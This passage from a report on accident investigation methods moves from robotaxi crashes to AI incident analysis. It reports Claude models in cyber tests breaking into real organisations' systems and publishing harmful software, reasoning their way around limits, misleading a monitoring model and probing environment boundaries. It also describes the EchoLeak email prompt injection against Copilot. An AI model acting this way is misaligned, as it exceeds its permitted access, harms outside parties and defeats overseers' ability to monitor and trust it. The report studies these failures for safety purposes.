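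The car did not catch this wrong answer, although it had stopped by itself and Waymo says its cars can reject advice. Markey's staff ask why it followed a dangerous answer. One possible reason is that it had little to check the answer against. Waymo's letter describes a 2024 video in which a car detects a cyclist about to cross the path an agent has suggested, and waits before taking it. In Austin, the agent was wrong about the thing the car was unsure of. The video shows that Waymo had anticipated advice that would be unsafe to follow immediately, but not that it had considered a false answer about a school bus. Design and test records from before January could show whether it had.

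The mistaken "no" sent the empty car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a mistaken "yes" would only have made it wait briefly. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any "no" about a school bus, but this would help only if the second agent did not have the same misleading view.

As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause. A School Bus Fleet headline said the board had determined human error, but the article itself said the probable cause was still undetermined. Koopman expects the final report one to two years after the investigation opened in January. Even if the board names the agent's answer as a cause, that would explain one of the more than 20 passes.

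### Moral crumple zones

By 2016 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was using the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people blame whoever is nearest to an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

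The Michigan agent fits this description well. They could answer a question but could not drive the car, and Waymo told Markey that its software is responsible for "all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". By the company's own account, then, the software was responsible for the decision to drive on. Waymo does not appear to have blamed the agent in public, though, so in this case it was the headline that shifted the blame to them.

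Elish's idea can be overused. The wrong answer was probably a real cause, since a "yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was. Her phrase helps a reviewer notice when a person's blame exceeds their control, but it doesn't measure how much blame they deserve.

### Does this let people off?

Critics object that if every mistake is a symptom of the system, nobody is accountable. In 2009 Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, doctors prominent in patient safety, argued that hospitals had taken the "no blame" approach too far. Many doctors still did not clean their hands reliably, even after hospitals had trained them and put dispensers within reach. Wachter and Pronovost thought that persistent offenders should face penalties, such as temporarily losing the right to treat patients.

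The usual reply is a "just culture", in which an employer's response depends on what a person did rather than how badly it turned out. In a version popularised in 2001 by the American safety consultant David Marx, the employer supports someone who makes an honest slip, coaches someone who takes a shortcut without seeing the danger, and disciplines someone who knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk. Wachter and Pronovost's persistent offenders could fall into the last group.

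Supporters of the new view argue that people who fear punishment hide mistakes. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to let air traffic controllers report their errors confidentially and without penalty, and reports rose from about 15 a year to 980. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment had discouraged reporting, though it does not show that flying became safer. Waymo's policy seems closer to the older view. The company told Markey that it "imposes instant decertification for mistakes" and makes agents retrain before they return. That may be sensible while somebody checks an agent's competence, but it also gives agents a reason not to report an error that nobody else has noticed.

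In a just culture, investigators have to tell an honest slip from recklessness, which is difficult because hindsight makes risks look more obvious than they were. One common method is the substitution test, in which they consider whether a similarly qualified person would have done the same thing in the same position. Waymo could run this test almost literally by mixing the images from 12 January into other agents' ordinary work. If many of those agents also answered "No", retraining only the original agent would achieve little.

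The new view can also excuse managers, because local rationality applies to them too. Waymo's managers had found and corrected a fault, knew of no collisions, and thought their cars were better than human drivers, so their decision to keep the cars driving at school times is easy to understand. But understanding the decision doesn't show whether it was acceptable, with 19 passes on record and a student in the road during one of them.

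The substitution test is also weaker for managers than for agents. If every robotaxi company would have kept its cars running, Waymo's managers would pass the test, however dangerous the practice was. Koopman proposes something like penalty points for robotaxis, which would not depend on anyone's state of mind. Repeated violations would force a company to stop or restrict its service, just as a human driver who broke the school bus law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence.

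## Do the methods find different causes in the same crash?

When researchers apply several investigation methods to one accident, they usually find the same faults in the last few minutes before it. The results differ much more on which managers, regulators and earlier decisions count as causes. The most useful comparison for AI covers a 2018 crash in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian.

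### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the car not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and relied on an operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

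The board said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

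*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, applied eight methods to the crash before the board had finished its investigation, using the board's preliminary report and news articles. It also assessed how many of six levels, from equipment up to government, each method covers.

| Method | What the analyst draws | Result for the Uber crash | Levels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
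| AcciMap | Decisions, actions and events at every level, joined by arrows | 39 of these, involving 19 people, organisations and things | 6 |
| CAST | The control structure | Weak controls at every level, including Volvo's decision to let Uber disable a safety system | 6 |
| EAST | Networks of tasks, information and participants | Faults in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 participants | 5 |
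| Fault tree | The combination of events that produced the crash | Herzberg's crossing, the disabled braking and the operator's late reaction, with reasons for each | 4 |
| FRAM | The functions that people and machines have to perform | 7 of 13 functions went wrong, all involving Herzberg, the car or the operator | 4 |
| HFACS | Standard categories based on the Swiss cheese model | 12 failures, none concerning government regulation | 4 |
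| STEP | A timeline for each participant | The sequence from the garage to the emergency call | 4 |
| Bow-tie | Threats on one side and consequences on the other | Six threats, each with a defence that did not work | 3 |

All eight analyses included the operator's inattention and the fact that Uber's engineers had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The NTSB described the braking design in its account of the crash but left it out of its statement of causes. The analyses differed mainly in how much they included beyond the car. The team's AcciMap and CAST analyses included the lack of standards and laws for testing automated vehicles, whereas the FRAM analysis covered only what happened on the road.

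Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap for investigating road crashes. Two of their four sets of criteria came from Jens Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap, which weakens the recommendation. They acknowledge that AcciMap's high score on one of these sets is no surprise. The same team carried out all eight analyses, so the results don't show what eight separate teams would have found.

None of the methods prevented a factual error. The team wrote that the road had no lighting and recommended improving it, but the NTSB found that street lights had lit the road.

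### A derailment and an outdoor accident

On 23 February 2007 a train derailed near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger. It had run over faulty points, the movable rails that guide trains from one track to another. The bars that kept the rails the right distance apart had come loose and broken. Five days earlier, a local manager who had volunteered to inspect the points forgot to do it.

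In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) examined the official report using AcciMap, STAMP and a version of the Swiss cheese model developed by Australian investigators. With each method they found the missed inspection, the limited access to the track and weaknesses in how the company Network Rail managed maintenance. With STAMP they also recorded what feedback managers lacked, which the other two analyses left out. But STAMP took about twice as long, and its results filled several documents instead of one diagram. They concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still worth using and that the three methods would differ little in a live investigation.

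On 7 January, inspectors found that the fasteners on one of the bars had failed. Workers replaced them, and they failed again within weeks. An investigator using any of the three methods could have identified the repeated failure as a precursor, even though the forgotten inspection could easily look like bad luck.

Underwood and Waterson did not measure how closely analysts agree. One of them did two of the analyses, the other did the third, and they discussed any differences until they agreed. All three analyses relied on the same official report, which contained no information about national government, so that level of the AcciMap stayed empty.

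Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, found significant differences between AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP analyses of an accident during a guided outdoor activity. But a different analyst or group applied each method, so the differences may come partly from the analysts. The researchers recommended adding standard categories of failure to AcciMap, which would limit how freely analysts can describe causes.

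### How often analysts agree

Researchers have used these methods far more often than they have tested them. A 2019 review by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues found 73 articles that applied systems methods to accidents since 1990. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) counts only three earlier studies of whether such methods give consistent or accurate results.

One of the three, *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018), compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The analyses that used STAMP had 65 per cent of their causes in common, and those that used AcciMap had 38 per cent. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 per cent. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of method changes the causes an investigator reports. However, it comes from a single accident, and the analysts may have described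 the same problem at different levels of detail.

In another study, by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022), three teams used AcciMap in health care and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. The teams identified physical causes more consistently than organisational ones. This weakens the case for AcciMap, since finding organisational causes is one of the main reasons to use it.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues trained safety practitioners in AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, then compared their analyses with those of experts (*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, 2021). For all three methods, the correlation between the practitioners' and experts' analyses was only weak to moderate.

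The 2023 study tested the same three methods on the Uber crash. Thirty people who worked in safety analysed it twice, four weeks apart. They received the causes in advance and only had to classify and connect them. Even so, agreement was weak to moderate, both between people and between each person's two attempts.

People using CAST agreed with each other significantly more than people using the other methods. That may be partly because they started with a partially completed form and had only 17 causes to place, compared with 37 for AcciMap. This comparison covered only ten participants. More experienced analysts might agree more often, but a real investigator has to find the causes as well as arrange them, which leaves more room for disagreement.

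### Four approaches to the Cruise crash

The table below applies the five whys, the Swiss cheese model, CAST and the new view to the crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. It is an illustration based on published facts, mostly from Koopman, rather than the result of four investigations, and other analysts could fill it in differently.

| Approach | First question asked | Causes found | Where the analysis stops | Likely fix | Could "chance" be an answer? |
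|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys | Why did the car drag her? | The software mistook the collision for a side impact, partly because the car's own body hid her from its laser sensors | At a fault that engineers can correct | Keep the car still after such a collision | Yes, if someone asks why she was in the lane and accepts "a freak collision" |
| Swiss cheese | Which safeguards should have protected her? | Late braking, a wrong classification, no wait for remote staff and no safety driver | At the decisions behind each weakness, or at a list of holes if the analyst uses the simple drawing | Make the car wait for remote staff, or bring back safety drivers | Yes, if the analyst thinks the holes lined up independently |
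| CAST | What must the car never do, and who should have prevented it? | Nothing stopped the car from moving before it had located everyone nearby, and remote staff had no say in the decision | At the boundary the investigators draw, perhaps the state regulators | Enforce that limit and require remote approval to move | Not for the hit-and-run, because investigators assume the worst conditions |
| New view | Why did each decision seem reasonable at the time? | Designers may have wanted to clear the road quickly after complaints about blocked traffic | When the investigators understand each decision, which takes interviews | Change the pressures and information behind the design | Only in the form "nobody could have known" |

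All four approaches lead to the decision to drive on, which Cruise found and corrected without using CAST. The question an investigator starts with can affect the answer more than the choice of method does. If an investigator using the five whys began by asking why the car hit the woman, the final answer would probably be that it accelerated towards a pedestrian on a crossing. That answer differs more from the first row of the table than the CAST row does.

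An analyst using the Swiss cheese model should notice that two of the safeguards shared a weakness. The software classified the impact using its tracking of objects just before the collision, and it had tracked the woman poorly since the Nissan hit her. Poor tracking therefore seems to have contributed to both the late braking and the wrong classification. Multiplying the chances of these two failures would make the crash look rarer than it was.

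CAST and the new view give investigators more reason to examine what people did after the crash. Remote staff saw the woman on the bonnet but called the crash a "minor collision", and Cruise also called it minor in its first alert to employees. Cruise's crisis team received no clear message about the dragging for more than six hours. Koopman found no sign that anybody working for Cruise called the emergency services, although a bystander did. An investigator who asked only why the car moved could miss all of this, even though a faster response might help the next victim.

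The new view's row is the most speculative, because the published reports do not explain why Cruise designed the pullover as it did. All four rows also rely on much the same evidence, so they probably agree more than four separate investigations would.

### Are causes found or chosen?

Investigators can find out whether Uber's engineers disabled the emergency braking, and they can test in a simulation whether the car would have stopped with it on. But no test can settle whether to call the disabled braking the cause, a contributing factor or part of the background.

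In *Death By Uber 4*, Green criticises the NTSB's choice from the perspective of the new view. The operator had completed the same route more than 70 times, and the board itself explained that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. Green suspects that the board followed a tradition of naming the last person who could have prevented an accident as the probable cause. He would instead ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the crash, and so puts both Uber and Herzberg ahead of the operator.

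Green's argument about the operator is persuasive, but his ranking of the causes is also a choice. He calls Herzberg's behaviour "probably the major cause" of her death. Even if she had the best chance to avoid the crash, a company testing cars on public roads has to expect people to cross in the wrong place.

The board's choice had little visible effect on its six recommendations, which all went to organisations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of vehicle licensing officials and one to Uber. The choice probably affected the operator's reputation more than the likelihood of another crash.

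After choosing a method, investigators still have to decide how far the investigation should go. Fowler, Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025), in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, asked the long-outdated ChatGPT 3.5 to apply CAST to a 1990 British Airways accident. Its first answer covered only maintenance technicians and their procedures. The model added the airline's quality control and the aviation authority after the researchers mentioned them.

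Combining several analysts' lists would help catch causes that one person missed. But *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that if the analysts are unreliable, this also adds false causes. An organisation still has to check each proposed cause against the evidence.

### Does a probability belong in an explanation?

Underwood and Waterson quote a 2006 passage in which James Reason and two colleagues described an accident as an "unlikely and often unforeseeable conjunction of several contributing factors". That description is hard to reconcile with Hopkins's defence of Reason, and it gives some support to a company that says the holes lined up by chance.

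The Uber analyses show why such a statement explains so little. Engineers often calculate the probability of an accident using fault trees, which have branches for the different ways it could happen. Stanton and colleagues needed no alternative branches in their tree because every event in it had already occurred.

The number of factors in the AcciMap doesn't show how unlikely the crash was, because many of the 39, including the disabled braking, the lack of testing standards and the operator working alone, were there throughout the trip. If each factor had an independent one-in-two chance of being present, all 39 would coincide about once in 550 billion trips. Each additional factor would then make the crash look twice as rare, so crashes would seem less likely the more thoroughly they were investigated.

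Frequencies help identify these standing conditions. Police said the operator looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles, and Stanton and colleagues calculated that her eyes were off the road for more than a quarter of the time. If that is right, a pedestrian crossing at a random moment would have had at least a one-in-four chance of meeting a car whose operator was not watching. Inattention that frequent is not a momentary lapse, so an investigator should then examine how Uber organised the work.

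Investigators also need probability to express doubt. On their Swiss cheese chart of the Grayrigg derailment, Underwood and Waterson used dashed lines for factors and links that were possible but not probable. The dashed lines show how confident the investigator is in a cause, whereas "one in 100 million miles" describes how often an event happens. An AI company could use dashed lines in the same way when its logs are incomplete.

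### Do broader analyses lead to better fixes?

Stanton and colleagues produced 21 recommendations from their AcciMap, compared with the NTSB's six. Some are specific, such as leaving the emergency braking on and putting two people in each test car. Others, such as developing new laws on vehicle automation, leave most of the details for someone else to work out. They also advised pedestrians to use designated crossings and avoid impairment by drugs. Like the weakest hospital recommendations, this advice relies on people behaving better. A list's length and the number of levels it covers don't show how many crashes its recommendations would prevent.

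The evidence from health care is not encouraging either. The English mental health trust that replaced root cause analysis with a broader approach still recommended mostly administrative measures.

*Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018) lists four train accidents in Britain that killed 28 people in total between October 2000 and November 2004. The country's independent rail investigators began work in October 2005, and by 2018 the main line had not had another train accident with more than one death. This might be partly due to their investigations, but Network Rail had also taken over the tracks in 2002. The run ended in August 2020, when a derailment in Scotland killed three people. Because these figures concern an investigating body, they are little help in deciding which method it should use.

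None of these studies shows that any method lowers accident rates. Hulme and colleagues concluded in 2021 that researchers still had to show that systems methods work. Serious crashes are too rare for a quick trial, but a company whose chatbot makes hundreds of different kinds of mistake could run one. It could randomly assign each kind to the five whys or CAST and make the recommended changes. It could then count how often each kind came back and how many hours the investigations took.

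## Can investigators find out why an AI model acted as it did?

Cruise's engineers could trace the dragging to a rule that made the car pull over after a side impact, because somebody had written that rule. Nobody writes most of the rules a language model follows, so investigators usually cannot look up why it gave a bad answer or took a harmful action. They can still test possible reasons, for example by running the same model again from just before it went wrong. They need the model, complete records and a lot of time to do this.

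### Why a model is harder to investigate than a machine

A broken valve stays broken while investigators take it apart, but a language model may not repeat a failure, because it calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one partly at random. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot makes a false promise about refunds 2 per cent of the time. If Asha asks it the same question 50 times, there is a 36 per cent chance that every answer will be correct even though the fault is still there.

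Developers train a model on examples and rewards, but even they may struggle to tell which part of the training caused a problem. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that OpenAI suspected several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

Models and records can also go out of date or disappear before a review ends. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside computer systems during a test in January. Anthropic investigated this case less thoroughly than more recent ones, partly because it had trained that model quite differently from its successors. Anthropic still had the records of this case, but Ezell and colleagues report that it normally keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days unless it detects a breach of its rules, and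 that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the company stores nothing by default.

With so little evidence, a reviewer might write "the model made a mistake" and end the investigation. That explanation is as incomplete as "human error". In the mattress case, the customer already knows that the chatbot was wrong. To prevent another false promise, the shop needs to know whether the cause was an outdated page, a badly worded instruction or something in the model's training.

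### Three kinds of factor

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. They divide possible causes into three groups and list the records an investigator needs for each.

| Factor | Examples | Main records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors, which stay the same from one use to the next | Training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | System documentation, logs of changes, and the inputs and outputs of each component |
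| Contextual factors, which belong to the particular use | An unclear request, a tool with too much access, or a misleading web page | The user's request, the material the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent handled the task | Overlooking information, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, or carrying out a good choice badly | The agent's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

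Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two groups. A reviewer who reports only that the model misunderstood a request has therefore identified the error but not the factors that led to it. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose private information. From public sources, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious email and the harmful reply. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. The model's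 written reasoning might show which fault occurred, which matters because the two need different repairs. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but outsiders cannot judge how well without the logs.

Unlike HFACS, the framework has no separate level for managers. An investigator could establish that poor training data caused an incident without asking who approved the data or why the company released the model.

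### Known and potential causes

Outsiders rarely get such records, so they have to say how much they are guessing. When Pittaras and McGregor labelled incidents from news reports, they marked a cause as "known" if they were nearly certain of it and "potential" if they thought it more likely than usual. They linked each label to the passage that supported it and explained their reasoning in a comment, so that others could disagree.

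When a report did not give a technical cause, the researchers looked at earlier incidents involving systems with similar goals and methods. This is sensible, but a guess about one incident can then become evidence for the next. Continuing to call these causes "potential" reduces that danger. A company that has its own logs and models can also test potential causes.

### Can software find the decisive mistake?

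Testing a cause is easier if investigators know which step to examine, but an agent may take more than 2,000 steps in a single run. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could find the decisive error in logs of failed runs, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The logs came from 127 multi-agent systems, and people had already labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time. No method identified the right step in more than 14.2 per cent of cases.

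Later that year, Alva West and colleagues improved on this by having a model work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Their method found the right step in about 47 per cent of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29 per cent of those from systems designed by people. An investigator who relied on either study's method would have blamed the wrong step more often than the right one, though both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

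### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's reviews of its own models in 2026 show how much an explanation can change as investigators run more tests. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached another company's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests asked Claude models to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Three models gained access to real organisations' systems, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, did so after publishing harmful software that 15 outside computers installed.

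Anthropic attributed the three incidents in 141,006 runs to the misconfiguration rather than to chance. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation, because they often wrote this in their reasoning. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped after recognising a real company.

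This first account was reasonable, since closing the connection would have prevented all of these incidents. It also fits Rasmussen's observation that investigators stop at a cause they know how to correct. Anthropic published the account only a week after starting its search.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported an incident that this account could not explain. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in a similar test, which it ran 122 times with several models. It found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI (2026) later wrote that the actions had caused no real-world harm.

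At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment failures to the operational one: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about the models' beliefs, which it had made "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

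Anthropic had also found the January incident while collecting transcripts, the full records of runs, for METR, an independent evaluator that had agreed to investigate separately. The July search had missed that incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

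A model that monitors another model can be misled by that model's justifications for its actions. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitoring system also based on a Claude model, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, the monitor flagged about half.

### Running the moment again

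Anthropic reached its new explanation mainly by reading the models' actions and written reasoning more closely, but it also studied their internal activity and reran parts of the incidents. The reruns test a proposed cause most directly. The researchers cut a transcript off just before an important action, changed one thing or nothing, and let the model continue many times. If a change makes the action much less common, whatever they changed probably contributed to it.

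The researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 had acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation. In some reruns, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the harmful software, they added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without the evidence. Its stated belief therefore explains little of what it did at that point. It abandoned its original plan only when the researchers stated explicitly that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated target in 22 per cent of reruns.

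Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. So two models that behaved similarly would need different corrections.

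The reruns also cast doubt on one of Anthropic's proposed fixes. In July the company had thought that clear limits in the instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Instructions at the start of a run lasting many hours might have even less effect, although a model may give a standing instruction more weight than a passing reminder.

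The research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. A single run, whether reassuring or alarming, is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

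Reruns also have limits. The model reads its own earlier misconduct in the transcript, which may make it more likely to continue. In the longer reruns, a Claude model had to invent the responses of outside systems, and Anthropic relied heavily on models to grade the results.

### Rare conditions, likely behaviour

Anthropic also built a simulated test that reproduced the main conditions of the incidents, including a task with no permitted solution and a realistic but fake internet. The test did not start from the original transcripts. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The table compares this result with two other counts, including one from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

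| What the researchers counted | Result | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents among all the transcripts Anthropic searched | 4 in about 481 million | About 1 in 120 million |
| Runs of AISI's test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Runs of Anthropic's simulation in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action | About 123 of 150 | 82% |

An event can be rare because its conditions are rare, yet likely when those conditions occur. Company A's robots fell on only one delivery in 50,000, but they fell at every rounded kerb. Most of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with breaking into networks, so they provide very little evidence about what Mythos 5 does when somebody gives it an impossible task of this kind and an open connection. The first row is accurate as a count and could support a claim that such incidents are extraordinary, but it doesn't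 measure how likely they are under those conditions.

The three rows count different things, and the last count is probably too high. The model running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 also correctly wrote that at least part of the situation was fake. This objection doesn't apply to AISI's test because the people affected were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated AISI's incident and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

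Seven other Claude models took severely harmful actions in 12 to 39 per cent of runs of Anthropic's simulation, so the conditions do not fully explain Mythos 5's higher rate. Something about the model itself must account for much of the difference.

Anthropic believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its public products have added safeguards. This is plausible for the break-ins. But Anthropic says it does not know how often normal use involves the conditions that provoke them, such as impossible tasks and unclear permission. In simulated software jobs that had nothing to do with hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundaries of its environment in 59 per cent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did.

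Milder cases have also occurred outside tests of hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier incidents. Still, these milder cases suggest that a tendency to work around obstacles is more widespread than the break-ins.

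### How far back do the causes go?

Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in the model's training and found no single root cause. It did find that it regrets releasing a version trained without certain exercises it had developed. In these exercises, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal range, and employees found this version much more usable.

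Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of leaving them out, because the second version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and finished its training with a wider range of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The release decision resembles OpenAI's with GPT-4o, since both companies had a weak warning but gave more weight to the evidence that people liked the model.

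Anthropic also suspects flawed training tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, or that reward cheating. During a pause in spring 2026, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of its training environments. It later trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this model attacked an outside company in 38 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's ordinary models never did. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. Biased reasoning did not become more common as Mythos 5's training went on, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

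Anthropic does not use Pittaras and McGregor's labels, but they fit its findings well:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The open internet connection | In the incidents Anthropic first reported, the models could not have reached outside systems without it | Known |
| A belief that everything was simulated | Changing what the research model wrote about this changed whether it stopped, but similar evidence hardly affected Mythos 5 | Known for the research model, doubtful for Mythos 5 |
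| An assumption of permission | Opus 4.7 mostly left the company alone when a notice forbade access | Known for Opus 4.7 |
| Too few exercises in accepting failure | A version of Mythos 5 with more of them showed less biased reasoning | Potential |
| Flawed training tasks | A model trained on many of them behaved worse in simulations | Potential |

Causes in training are the least certain, yet they may matter most for the next model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better in these tests. The models' training may have improved, or they may recognise tests more often. If they are only recognising tests, better scores would not show that a real incident has become less likely.

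### What interpretability can add

Investigators who take the new view of human error would ask an operator why an action seemed reasonable. They can ask a model the same question by pausing a transcript and inserting a message, but the answers are unreliable. When researchers asked Mythos 5 an ordinary question, 13 per cent of its answers included an admission that its actions might cause real harm. The figure rose to 27 per cent when they described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read.

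Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, so they do not have to rely on its own account. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates the numbers inside a model at a given moment into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 had referred to its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, or 19 per cent, the tool's translation indicated that the environment was real. A second tool found slightly more internal activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" when the model called its environment a simulation.

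These results are consistent with doubts that the model did not write down, but they are weak evidence. The autoencoder's translations can include made-up content, and even an accurate one can be ambiguous. One translation described some of Mythos 5's answers as "building a justification for continuing". This could mean that the model was looking for an excuse, or it could simply summarize what the model was writing, which was an argument that its situation was simulated and that it could carry on. Anthropic called the results inconclusive on their own, and it places more trust in a model's written reasoning and answers because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

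For now, interpretability is more useful for choosing what to test than for establishing a cause. If a target is real according to the translation but fake according to the model's reasoning, an investigator has good reason to rerun the model from that point. Even a reliable translation would not fully explain why the model acted as it did, because a model could represent a company as real without that representation influencing what it does next.

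## What should a review do before it calls a failure rare?

A review can reasonably call a failure rare only after someone has counted the failures properly, and it still has to explain them. The procedure below combines practices from hospitals and software companies with tests that are possible only on AI systems. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

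| Step | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the system as it was | An update may make the failure impossible to reproduce | Practical experience |
| 2. State the frequency and the cause as separate claims | Neither reveals the other | Logic |
| 3. Give the count, exposure and reference class | Changing any of them can make a failure look rare | Arithmetic |
| 4. Search logs, complaints and earlier incidents | The first known failure may not be the first | Individual cases |
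| 5. Rerun the case many times and vary the conditions | A single run is weak evidence of how a system behaves | Experiments on AI models |
| 6. Name the safety constraint that should have held | A fix for one case may leave similar cases dangerous | Argument |
| 7. Grade the fixes by strength | Reminders are easy to recommend and easy to forget | Studies of workplace accidents |
| 8. Test the fixes on near variants | A fix may work only for the case that prompted it | Argument |
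| 9. Track whether the failure returns | Nobody can otherwise tell whether the fix worked | Arithmetic and hospital practice |
| 10. Write "cause unknown" where that is the finding | A guess can end the search for the real cause | Argument |

### An urgent appointment disappears

Suppose a hospital group lets an AI agent book, move and cancel outpatient appointments. The agent handles 400,000 bookings in its first year. In the last month of that year, it cancels an urgent examination for a man with suspected bowel cancer. He assumes the hospital will send a new date, and doctors find his cancer eleven weeks later than they should have. Managers know of no other case. A weak review might conclude:

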